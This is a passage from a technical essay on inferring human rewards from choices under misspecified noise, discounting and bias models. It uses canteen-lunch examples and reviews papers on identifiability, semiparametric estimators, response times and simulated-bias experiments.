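| Softmax | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |

The softmax row is relevant to heavy-tailed errors. If the customer's errors follow the Cauchy curve, she still chooses her favourite dish most often, so an analyst who assumes the softmax model will correctly learn which dish it is.

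The analyst can still rank policies wrongly, because that ranking depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose she chooses soup over a sandwich 75 per cent of the time and soup over ham 99.9 per cent of the time. If soup has reward 0 and the sandwich −1, her true reward for ham is −318, but the analyst infers −6.3. The analyst therefore concludes that soup on nine days and ham on the tenth, which averages −0.63, is better than a sandwich every day, which averages −1. The soup and ham plan is in fact far worse, since it averages −31.8 under her true rewards.

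### Large errors from small mistakes

The 2024 paper measures the size of errors with a STARC metric, a type of distance between reward functions that Skalse and others had introduced the year before. The calculation takes all the reward functions that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce from the original and selects the one whose list of numbers has the smallest Euclidean length. It then divides that list by its length to remove the scale. The distance between two reward functions is half the Euclidean distance between their resulting lists. It is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

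By this measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in the observed policy, because people who are nearly indifferent can behave almost identically while having opposite preferences. With β = 1, a customer who prefers soup by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of days, and one who prefers the sandwich by 0.01 takes soup on 49.75 per cent. They rank the two options in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1.

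Skalse and Abate concede that such tiny rewards are not very worrying on their own, but they prove that excluding short reward functions doesn't solve the problem. Adding 100 to every dish's reward makes a reward function long without changing anyone's choices. Even so, the practical harm in this example is slight, because if a program confused the two customers, each of them would lose 0.01 in reward per lunch.

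Their theorems about wrong parameters are more troubling. A wrong β does not affect the ranking, but any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more in every environment where actions affect what happens next. They explain this with an example in which a person can go from the first of three states to the last either directly or through the middle one.

A student who decides each evening whether to revise for a test the next day faces the same kind of choice. Suppose revising has a reward of −89 that evening and brings 100 the next day, which she discounts by a factor of 0.9. Revising is then worth −89 + 90 = 1 to her, so with β = 1 she revises on 73.1 per cent of evenings. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.95 can fit her choices perfectly with rewards of −94 and 100, since −94 + 95 is also 1. But a program that plans for her with those rewards and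 her real factor of 0.9 will value revising at −94 + 90 = −4 and recommend not revising, which reverses the whole ranking because she has only one decision to make.

The error in the value of revising is 0.05 times the inferred reward for the next day. If the error in the discount factor were ten times smaller, rewards ten times larger would produce the same error in value, so no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. The analyst could also have explained the choices on the same evenings by a reward of 1 for revising and nothing the next day, which would lead to the right advice under any discount factor. The choices fit both explanations equally well, so which one is inferred depends on the prior, and a normal prior centred on zero would strongly favour the second.

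A mistake about the transition probabilities can do the same through S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where trying to step right moves the agent straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so they make stepping right equally attractive on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the first rewards a step to the right and the second penalises it.

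### People whose plans change

All the standard models assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) examine what we can infer about such people from their choices.

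Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. But after the purchase, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

The person's behavior depends on how she deals with this reversal. A resolute person keeps to her original plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership but then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it. Exponential discounting never produces such reversals. An analyst who assumed exponential discounting and perfect choice could explain the naive person's behavior only by supposing that she doesn't mind paying for a membership she won't use.

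Getting the model right doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate define softmax versions of the three types and assume the analyst knows the person's type, discount function and β. Her behaviour is still compatible with reward functions that have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds in nearly every environment whose episodes are sure to end, unless the exponential factor equals the weight she gives to the next step, which is 0.5 in the gym example. So a program meant to help her act more consistently couldn't work out the best plan from her behaviour alone.

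### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the choice model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's actions, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred ones.

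Their first theorem, however, is negative. If actions are continuous, then for any data there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose θ* is far from the inferred value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her θ determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. She picks exactly 1, so an analyst who assumes a softmax policy infers that θ is close to 1.

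But suppose that people with θ near 0 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 1. Then someone who picks a number in that interval may have a true θ near 0. If the interval is a trillionth wide, people with the quirk pick from it only about once in 3,400 choices, so the assumed policy is almost right. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk would have to match the recorded actions exactly.

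Their second theorem excludes such quirks by requiring strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some constant c > 0. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × KL divergence,

so a more accurate choice model gives a tighter guarantee on the reward. The condition can fail in quite ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid on which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

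They also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to a mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, it is at most

2·(number of actions)·(largest reward)·|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

This limit can be very loose in practice. The paper's own grid tests had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If a person acted on a discount factor of 0.97 instead, the formula would allow a divergence of 500, which is far too large to guarantee anything.

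The experiments therefore matter more than the constants. In three eight-by-four grids, simulated people tried to reach a goal worth 3 without falling into lava, and could settle for a nearer square worth 1. Some underestimated the 30 per cent chance of moving in an unintended direction, and others cared too little about the future. The program had to infer the goal's value from 64 options between 1 and 4. Further tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The simulated players either misjudged the engines or were still learning the game, and the program inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 recorded actions.

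Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The analyst's model mixed this imitation with a near-optimal player, and the error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation's share grew. In the simulated tests, too, the reward error grew no faster than the divergence, and Hong and colleagues found no case in which a slightly wrong model led to a very wrong reward.

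This is encouraging, but the tests were easy in that each had a single unknown number within a narrow range, so the program couldn't shift reward between states as the analyst of the student did. The imitation also merged ten players into one, which would hide anything only one of them wanted.

### Worst cases, ordinary cases and tails

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they allow different reward functions. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any rewards, and a single bad pair makes a model fail their definition. Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards and a unique best-fitting θ. If no reward in the student's case could exceed 3, a mistake of 0.05 in the discount factor would change the value of revising by at most 0.15, and the advice would be wrong only if she were nearly indifferent. In an even safer case from Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper, only one transition in the environment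 carries any reward, and a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume rewards are unambiguous and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring error by Euclidean distance, since two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. These are fair criticisms of the second theorem as a general guarantee, but a worst case over all conceivable rewards is a poor forecast for a person whose rewards are moderate. Skalse and Abate suggest a probabilistic version, which would require a prior over reward functions.

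Neither side studied tails, and neither measure of error suits strong preferences well. The customer's true rewards for soup, sandwich and ham are 0, −1 and −318, and the inferred ones are 0, −1 and −6.3. Her aversion to ham is about fifty times stronger than the analyst thinks, but the STARC distance between the two sets of rewards is only 0.07. The distance tracks regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, which her aversion to ham makes very large. Choosing ham every tenth day and soup on the others, instead of daily sandwiches, lowers her average reward by 30.8 per day, but this is only about a tenth of the 318 between the best and worst policies.

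The bound that Hong and colleagues prove includes a multiplier, 2/c, which grows as the analyst allows for stronger preferences. For a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and an unknown reward gap, c equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option at the largest gap the analyst considers possible. The multiplier is about 10 if that gap is 1, 300 if it is 5, and 44,000 if it is 10.

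The theorem requires both the person's real policy and the assumed one to be log-concave, which rules out Cauchy errors. With unlimited data, the inequality holds as long as the assumed model is log-concave, so it covers a logistic analyst and a customer with Cauchy errors. Suppose both curves are scaled so that a gap of 1 means the better option is chosen 75 per cent of the time. If the customer takes the better dish 90 per cent of the time, her true gap is 3.1 and the analyst infers 2.0, an error of 1.1 against the theorem's limit of 1.6. At 99 per cent, the true gap is 32, the analyst infers 4.2, and the theorem limits the error to 27 million. An analyst who switched to the Cauchy curve would get her gaps right but lose the guarantee, because that curve stops being log-concave at a gap of about 0.43, where people choose the better option only 63 per cent of the time.

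## What choices reveal when the noise distribution is unknown

An analyst who assumes logistic errors will badly underestimate the strongest preferences of a customer whose errors follow the Cauchy curve. But the analyst doesn't have to choose a curve in advance. Nonparametric and semiparametric methods from statistics and economics estimate part of the model from the data without assuming a specific form for it. Some estimate the reward function this way and keep the softmax choice model. Others estimate the link function this way, and only these drop the assumption about the tail of the error distribution.

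### Flexible rewards with softmax noise

In 2011 Sergey Levine and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features in maximum-entropy IRL with a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth functions. A driver's inferred reward could then fall steeply with the first left turn and hardly at all with the fifth, without anyone specifying that shape beforehand. They still modeled the probability of a choice as exponential in its value.

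*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) lets the reward be any bounded function of state and action, and derives confidence intervals for quantities that depend on it, such as the return of an untried policy. The derivation uses the fact that, under the softmax model, the logarithm of the observed policy is a possible reward function. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so it gives the same differences in value between policies.

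For a single choice between soup and ham, this amounts to reading the gap off the logistic curve. If a customer takes soup on 9,990 of 10,000 days, the estimate is 6.3 on the common scale however flexible the reward function is, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.7 to 6.9. The interval allows for chance variation in the record but not for a wrong curve, so its upper end is far below the 318 that the Cauchy curve gives. The method also requires every action to have some minimum probability, which excludes a vegetarian who never takes ham.

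Economists have long worried about assuming the wrong noise distribution. In their survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) call this an important issue for discrete choice models because it affects what the fitted model predicts about situations that haven't happened.

### Curved rewards or heavy-tailed noise

Suppose the canteen puts out two trays with the same lunch, one of which also has a voucher for £x. The customer is usually looking at her phone, and she takes the tray without the voucher with probability 1/(2 + x). She does so half the time when the voucher is worth nothing, one time in ten when it is worth £8, and one time in a hundred when it is worth £98.

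One analyst assumes logistic noise with β = 1 and concludes that the reward of a voucher is log(1 + x), since

1 / (1 + exp(log(1 + x))) = 1/(2 + x).

Another assumes that the reward is x, and concludes that the noise in the gap has the density 1/(2 + |u|)², whose tail is as heavy as the Cauchy's. Both models fit all these choices exactly, but in the first, extra pounds matter less and less to her and her errors are thin-tailed, while in the second, every pound matters equally and she sometimes makes enormous errors.

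The two analysts would give her different advice if she had to choose between a certain £8 voucher and a one-in-five chance of a £98 voucher. She should take the certain voucher under the first model (an expected reward of 2.2 against 0.9) and the gamble under the second (19.6 against 8).

For any link function, an analyst can stretch all the reward gaps with an increasing function m and compress the curve to match, without changing the choice probabilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that choice probabilities alone therefore determine the gaps only up to an increasing transformation, while a program that has to trade one reward against another needs them up to a common factor.

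### Measuring a large gap in small steps

A third tray can show which analyst is right. If the vouchers are worth nothing, £4 and £9, the first model gives odds of 10 to 5 for the £9 tray over the £4 tray, so the customer should take the £9 tray 67 per cent of the time. In the second model the gap is 5, so she should take it 86 per cent of the time. A few dozen choices would usually be enough to tell.

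Because gaps add up along a chain of options, any transformation m that leaves the model intact must satisfy, for successive gaps u and v,

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v),

and the only increasing functions that do so for all u and v multiply every gap by the same number. As Kallus proves, this pins down the relative sizes of the gaps if the data are rich enough. Next to every gap that occurs, they must also contain chains with every small extra step, and people must have compared all three pairs in each chain.

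An experimenter could use this to measure the tail directly. They would first find a series of dishes in which each beats the next 75 per cent of the time, so that each step is a gap of 1 whatever the curve. They would then offer choices between dishes several steps apart. The table gives the percentage of choices that should go to the worse dish.

| Steps apart | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
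| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 5.3 |

In a hundred choices between dishes six steps apart, the customer would almost certainly make at least one mistake under the Cauchy curve, but would have an 87 per cent chance of making none under the logistic. So a tail as heavy as the Cauchy's should be easy to detect, provided the noise has the same distribution for every pair. If the customer chooses more carefully when more is at stake, the number of mistakes will reflect that as well.

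The vegetarian is a harder case, because there may be no dishes between the ones she likes and the ones she refuses. Suppose the meatless dishes all have rewards within 1 of each other, and the meat dishes are all far below them. An analyst could subtract another 50 from the reward of every meat dish and shift the far part of the curve outwards by 50. The gaps would still add up, and every predicted probability would stay the same. Without intermediate dishes, or something else that can compensate her for eating meat, her choices don't reveal the size of her aversion, even with unlimited data.

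### Estimating trade-offs without a curve

Several older estimators avoid assuming a curve when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the customer chooses between two counters that differ in price and waiting time. If a pound has a reward of 1, the only unknown is c, the reward lost per minute of waiting, and each value of c gives a predicted reward gap for every recorded choice.

In 1975 Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator. For each candidate c, it counts the choices in which she took the counter with the higher predicted reward, then selects the c with the highest count. A choice that goes against the prediction lowers the count by only one, however large the predicted gap, so one misread sign matters little. The noise can have a different distribution for each choice, as long as it is equally likely to favour either counter. However, the estimator converges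 slowly. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that its error shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary logistic regression.

Maximum score estimation can measure a preference only from the point where the customer's probability of choosing an option crosses 50 per cent. If the canteen discounts ham by at most £5 and the vegetarian still refuses it most of the time, every estimate of the aversion above £5 gets the same score.

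Stephen Cosslett's 1983 estimator also uses the choice frequencies. For each c, it sorts the choices by the predicted gap in favour of counter A, records 1 if she took A and 0 if she didn't, and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes this record most probable. If one value of c gives the order 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the best curve has probabilities 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, because the fitting procedure averages neighbours that are out of order. The likelihood is then ¼. If another value gives the order 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the likelihood is 1, so the estimator ranks that value higher. However, the fitted curve is exactly 1 above the largest gap at which she didn't take A, so a choice there has the same likelihood whether the gap is 10 or 100.

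Roger Klein and Richard Spady replaced this stepped curve with a smooth one in 1993. To predict one choice, their method averages the outcomes of other choices with similar predicted gaps. According to Kallus, in large samples it reaches the best precision possible without knowing the curve, a limit Cosslett had derived.

Stochastic transitivity models drop the single curve too. They require only that people rank the options in some order, and that replacing an option with a higher-ranked one never lowers the chance of winning. If soup beats curry 70 per cent of the time and curry beats a stale roll 80 per cent of the time, soup must beat the roll at least 80 per cent of the time. Nihar Shah and colleagues showed in 2016 that an analyst can estimate the choice probabilities about as fast under this condition as under the Bradley-Terry model, though the best estimate is hard to compute. But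 the model has no reward gaps, so it could predict how often people choose soup over the roll but not how long they would queue for it.

### Language models with an unknown link

Kallus adapts these methods to RLHF. If the penalty for departing from the original model π_ref is c times the KL divergence, the best policy π* gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/c). Rearranging this for two answers gives

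r(y₁) − r(y₀) = c·[log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π*(y₀)/π_ref(y₀))].

Any candidate policy therefore implies a reward gap for every comparison, up to the factor c. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these gaps into the logistic curve and maximises the likelihood. Kallus treats the curve as an unknown increasing function, which also absorbs c.

Kallus proposes three ways to do this. One follows Cosslett and refits a non-decreasing curve as the policy changes, and another follows Klein and Spady. The third extends a method that Aaron Han published in 1987, and is designed to predict a larger gap for pairs in which the first answer won than for pairs in which it lost. The Klein-Spady version can't distinguish a reward function from its negative, so Kallus adds a check that people choose an answer more often when its predicted lead is larger. The check relies on people tending to choose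 what they want, the same assumption as a positive β.

His guarantees require that the model can represent the best policy and that the same curve applies to every question and pair of answers. For the Klein-Spady and Han versions, the curve's slope must also stay above some positive minimum across the full range of gaps. This is awkward for strong preferences, because the usual curves are almost flat at large gaps. The logistic curve's slope at a gap of 10 is about 0.00005.

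The guaranteed convergence rates also vary widely. For one moderately complex class of policies, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) for the Klein-Spady version and n^(−1/12) for the Han version. Halving the bound would take about 16 times as much data with Klein-Spady and 4,096 times as much with Han. Kallus proves that the Cosslett version converges but gives no rate.

In his first experiment, simulated people chose between pairs of ten possible actions, and each program learned from 1,000 comparisons. The link function was an even mixture of two logistic curves, shifted by s in opposite directions:

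½·σ(4(u − s)) + ½·σ(4(u + s)),

where σ is the logistic function and u is the gap. With s = 0 it is an ordinary logistic curve, and all the methods did well. As s increased to 1.5, the reward that DPO achieved fell, while the Klein-Spady version stayed the best throughout. The Cosslett version did less well but was hardly affected by the shift. The Han version lost ground, because in practice it replaces the ranking objective with a logistic approximation.

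The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and rated answers. The model generated two answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scored them, and Kallus produced the preferences from the scores using the same family of curves. DPO again deteriorated as the curve moved away from the logistic, and the three alternatives held up better. This time the Han version was the most stable, while the other two gave noisy results. Kallus ran each condition only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively.

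Neither experiment tested heavy tails. Shifting the two logistic curves apart flattens the middle of the link, and at s = 1.5 the slope at zero is about a hundredth of its original value. Far from zero, the mixture still approaches 0 and 1 exponentially, at the same rate as the original curve. The results show that learning the curve helps when people barely notice moderate differences, which is a separate problem from rare, large mistakes.

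### Varying what is at stake

If there are no intermediate dishes, the canteen can vary the price instead. Suppose ham is x pounds cheaper than soup, where x varies randomly from day to day. Without noise, the vegetarian takes the ham once x exceeds her aversion w, so the discount at which she switches measures w in pounds. With noise, the share of days on which she takes the ham at each discount estimates the link function, so with enough variation in price an analyst could even test for thin tails in field data.

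Arthur Lewbel turned this into an estimator in 1997. Let a be 1 if she takes the ham and 0 if she doesn't, and let f(x) be the probability density of the discount. The estimate of ham's reward relative to soup is the average of

(a − 1[x > 0]) / f(x),

where 1[x > 0] is 1 if ham is cheaper and 0 otherwise. Suppose x is spread evenly between −£20 and £20, so that f(x) = 1/40, and she switches at exactly £8. On the fifth of days when x is between 0 and £8, the formula gives −40, and on all other days it gives 0. The average is −8, as it should be. If her noise averages zero, the errors on either side cancel and the average is still −8, provided the discounts cover the range in which she makes errors. But if they only run from −£5 to £5, she never takes the ham and the estimate is −5, which is just the largest discount on offer.

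Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, use this method to rank items such as sports teams. In their main simulation, they compared every pair of 101 items once and repeated this 1,000 times. They also fitted a Bradley-Terry model with the same covariates. The table gives the average error in the estimated merit of an item whose true merit was 0.46.

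| True noise | Semiparametric estimate | Bradley-Terry estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | −0.008 | 0.167 |
| Logistic, variance 1 | −0.016 | 0.206 |
| Mixture of two normals, variance 1 | 0.006 | 0.216 |
| Standard logistic, variance 3.3 | −0.070 | 0.012 |

As expected, the Bradley-Terry model does better when its assumption holds. But the second row also has logistic noise, with a smaller variance, and the Bradley-Terry fit goes wrong there because Song and colleagues fixed both the noise scale and the effect of one covariate. Estimating the scale would remove this error, and probably much of the error in the first and third rows. The simulation therefore shows more about the effect of a wrong scale than of a wrong shape, and all four of its noise distributions were thin-tailed.

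Song and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry model estimated the effects of the other two covariates with almost no bias, whatever the noise. They suggest this may be because so many comparisons contribute to those two estimates. A simpler explanation is that, in their design, the direct effects of the two covariates exactly cancel their indirect effects through the covariate that plays the role of the discount, so their net effect is zero, and stretching the scale leaves zero unchanged.

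Dividing by f(x) makes the estimate unstable when extreme discounts are rare. If the discounts follow a normal distribution, an unexpected choice at four standard deviations counts about 3,000 times as much as one near the centre. One such choice in a record of 10,000 would move the estimate by three-quarters of a standard deviation. Khan and Tamer (2010) prove in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation* that if identifying a quantity requires arbitrarily large weights, no method can estimate it at the usual rate, even though unlimited data would reveal it exactly. The rate depends on how the tails of the discount and noise distributions compare, and in some of their examples it is as slow as n^(−1/4).

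For Lewbel's estimator, the variance is finite only if the integral of

P(unexpected choice at x) / f(x)

is finite, so large discounts have to be common relative to large errors. With logistic noise, normally distributed discounts are already too concentrated near zero. This may explain part of the semiparametric error in the last row of the table, where Song and colleagues combined a normal covariate with wide logistic noise and the estimate came out too low. If the noise has a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the distribution of discounts needs a tail so heavy that its own mean is infinite. Leaving the curve open therefore works worst for the heavy-tailed errors that are the main reason for doing it. The canteen would have to offer enormous discounts fairly often to learn how the vegetarian behaves when they are on offer.

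### What response times add

Without any assumption about the noise, choice frequencies don't show which of two options has the higher average reward for a person. Suppose the customer's reward for soup minus her reward for a sandwich includes noise of +1 on nine days out of ten and −9 on the tenth, which averages zero. If the sandwich is better by 0.5 on average, soup is ahead by 0.5 on the nine days and behind by 9.5 on the tenth, so she chooses soup 90 per cent of the time.

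Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can solve this problem. People usually decide faster when one option is far ahead, so the customer would dither over the soup and grab the sandwich. Suppose decision time depends only on the size of the momentary lead, and falls as the lead grows. If T is soup's lead on a given day, counting how often she picks soup within a time limit is the same as counting how often T exceeds some value v. The average lead is

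E[T] = ∫ (P(T > v) − P(T < −v)) dv, for v from 0 to infinity.

So if, for every limit, she picks soup within the limit at least as often as the sandwich, soup's average reward is at least as high as the sandwich's. In the example, she picks the sandwich more often within short limits, so an analyst using this test would not draw the wrong conclusion from the 90 per cent.

Standard random utility models and the drift-diffusion models that psychologists use always produce data that pass the test. Response times are more informative under further assumptions. In the discussion-paper version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) report that if the noise is symmetric, an analyst can infer preferences between options that nobody has compared. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the analyst can predict the choice probabilities.

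Response times are especially useful for strong preferences, because they keep changing after the choices have become unanimous. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap Δ, with random fluctuations along the way, and the person decides when it reaches a barrier at distance b on either side. The probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bΔ)), and the average decision time is

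(b/Δ)·tanh(bΔ).

With b = ½, this is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. When the vegetarian's gap rises from 10 to 20, her error rate falls from one in 22,000 to one in 485 million, a change too small to detect in any record of her lunches. But her decision time halves, from 20 to 10 per cent of the time she needs when indifferent.

If the two choices are coded as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals Δ/b in this model. In 2024, Shen Li and colleagues used this ratio to learn rewards from choices and response times together. In 2025, Ayush Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to more flexible reward models. They also showed that, for linear rewards, the error of learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows only polynomially when response times are included.

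These gains depend on the drift-diffusion model, which brings back a logistic curve and adds assumptions about time. The general test of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues makes weaker assumptions but gives only the direction of a preference. Recorded times also include reading and moving, which can take longer than an easy decision. A rater who clicks at random without reading will also be fast, and a program that treats speed as a sign of a large gap could mistake those clicks for strong preferences.

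## Experiments with simulated people whose rewards are known

To test how well a method infers rewards, researchers must compare its output with the true reward function, which is unknown for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out that asking volunteers doesn't solve this, because the experimenters would have to infer the volunteers' rewards using the same kind of assumptions they wanted to test. *Human irrationality* therefore uses simulated people. The experimenter writes down a reward function and a rule for choosing, a computer generates the behaviour, and an inference program given only that behaviour tries to recover the rewards. The experimenter can then measure the error exactly.

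### Systematic biases mistaken for noise

Chan and colleagues took the equation that a perfect planner uses to value actions and changed one part of it at a time. Some of their simulated people looked only a few steps ahead or discounted the future hyperbolically. Others exaggerated the chance of good outcomes, overestimated their control over random events, felt losses more strongly than gains, or cared only about the best moment of an experience.

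The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The score was the log loss, the average of −log(posterior probability of the true reward function), so lower is better. A program that learned nothing and assigned equal probability to all 64 would score log 64, or 4.16.

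A program that assumed softmax choices with β = 10 did far worse than one that was given the person's bias. It could even do worse than a program that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid example, a small prize lies near the person and another further away. Someone who plans only four steps ahead doesn't take the distant prize into account, so she walks to the near one, and the softmax program infers that the distant prize can't be worth much more than the near one.

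Suppose the near prize is worth 1 and the distant one 4, and ignore the cost of walking. With β = 10, the softmax model gives her choice of the near prize a probability of about 10⁻¹³. The probability would be one half if both prizes were worth 1, so a single walk practically rules out the true rewards. A heavy-tailed choice model protects the estimate against occasional slips, but it only delays this result when she keeps repeating the same error. Under the Cauchy curve, her choice has a probability of about 1 per cent, so eight such walks count against the true rewards as strongly as one does under the softmax model.

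Knowing roughly what the bias is helps much more. In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the softmax program. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting, worked better than treating short-sightedness as noise.

Bias can make a person's reward easier to infer if the program models the bias exactly. In a driving simulation, a program inferred which of four weights a driver put on speed. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they all merged into traffic in much the same way, and the log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing uniformly. When they planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

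Chan and colleagues also prove that softmax mistakes can be informative, because the error rate shows how large the reward gap between two options is, while a perfect chooser's decisions show only which option is better. But their proof assumes that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly, and when preferences are strong, even estimating those probabilities roughly would require a very large number of observed choices.

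### Assuming more noise than there is

Part of the harm in these tests may come from the β of 10, which assumes that people almost never make a mistake that loses much reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied what happens when β is wrong. Their simulated people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and each colour had its own reward. The program used five demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops to choose among 1,000 possible reward functions. They measured regret, the reward lost by planning with the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

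Regret was high when the program assumed β = 1 and the person was much noisier than that, but it hardly increased when the person was more reliable than the program assumed. When the program first estimated β from choices made under known rewards, it did about as well as a program that knew the true β.

This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact. The theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the analyst compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' program had five answers and a fixed list of reward functions. If the person picks an option worse by Δ, the probability of that choice under her true reward function is at most exp(−βΔ). For Δ = 1, this limit is 37 per cent if the program assumes β = 1 and 0.0045 per cent if it assumes β = 10. With the higher value, one clumsy demonstration can all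 but eliminate her true reward function.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is safe because, for a person who never errs, the true reward function maximises the likelihood whatever β the program assumes. This is wrong for finite β, because a record without mistakes is always more probable under a larger gap in reward between the options than the true one. The case for underestimating β therefore depends on the simulations, which measured regret. Regret stays at zero when a program misjudges the size of a preference but still picks the right plan.

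They then simulated biased people. Fitting β reduced regret for people who were short-sighted or cared only about the best moment, but not for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied with her rewards, so a value estimated under one reward function didn't carry over to another. Even a close fit didn't ensure that the rewards could be identified. With a discount factor of 0.1, the softmax model reproduced the short-sighted behaviour almost perfectly, but it did so equally well with nearly every reward function.

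Seven real people also took part. The experimenters told them what each colour was worth, so the true rewards were known. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. The program estimated β from four of the reward functions and tried to infer the fifth. Using the fitted β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference to inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison, because comparisons are more informative when people are very noisy. The study had only 175 comparisons, too few to measure the rate of rare mistakes.

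A program that chooses its own questions has a further problem if its model is wrong. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated people who accepted or refused gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss. These people followed cumulative prospect theory, in which small probabilities get too much weight and losses count for more than equal gains. The program assumed they weighted outcomes by their true probabilities. In each of 1,000 simulations, it asked 100 questions from a pool of 200 gambles, and its score was its log loss on the whole pool.

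Choosing the most informative question each time led to good predictions sooner than asking at random when the program's model was right. But when the simulated people followed prospect theory, which made the model wrong, this method led to worse predictions than random questions did. A wrong model also gives wrong estimates of how informative each question is, so the program collects answers about an unrepresentative set of gambles. This matters for seldom-tested preferences, because the obvious way to learn them is to ask about them directly.

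Sloman and colleagues reduced the disadvantage by making the program assume more noise than there was. In a simpler test, where the program fitted a straight line to data from a curve, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 eliminated the disadvantage. This happened even when the program kept the questions it had chosen under the lower setting, so better questions did not explain the improvement.

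Part of this improvement may come from the scoring. Log loss divides each squared error by the assumed variance, so when the standard deviation is ten times larger, the same error adds a hundredth as much to the loss. The assumed noise doesn't change the fitted line, except by changing the prior's influence. Assuming more noise therefore makes a program less confident in its wrong predictions, but may not make its estimates of people's preferences more accurate.

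Lowering β also makes each answer count for less, as Sloman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a customer prefers either soup or a sandwich by 1. If she takes the soup, the odds that she prefers it rise by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1 but only 1.1 with β = 0.1, so it takes ten soup choices at the lower β to raise the odds as much as one does at the higher. Lowering β raises the assumed error rate for every difference in reward, whereas a heavy tail raises it mainly for large differences. Neither study tested a heavy tail.

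### Options the person never considered

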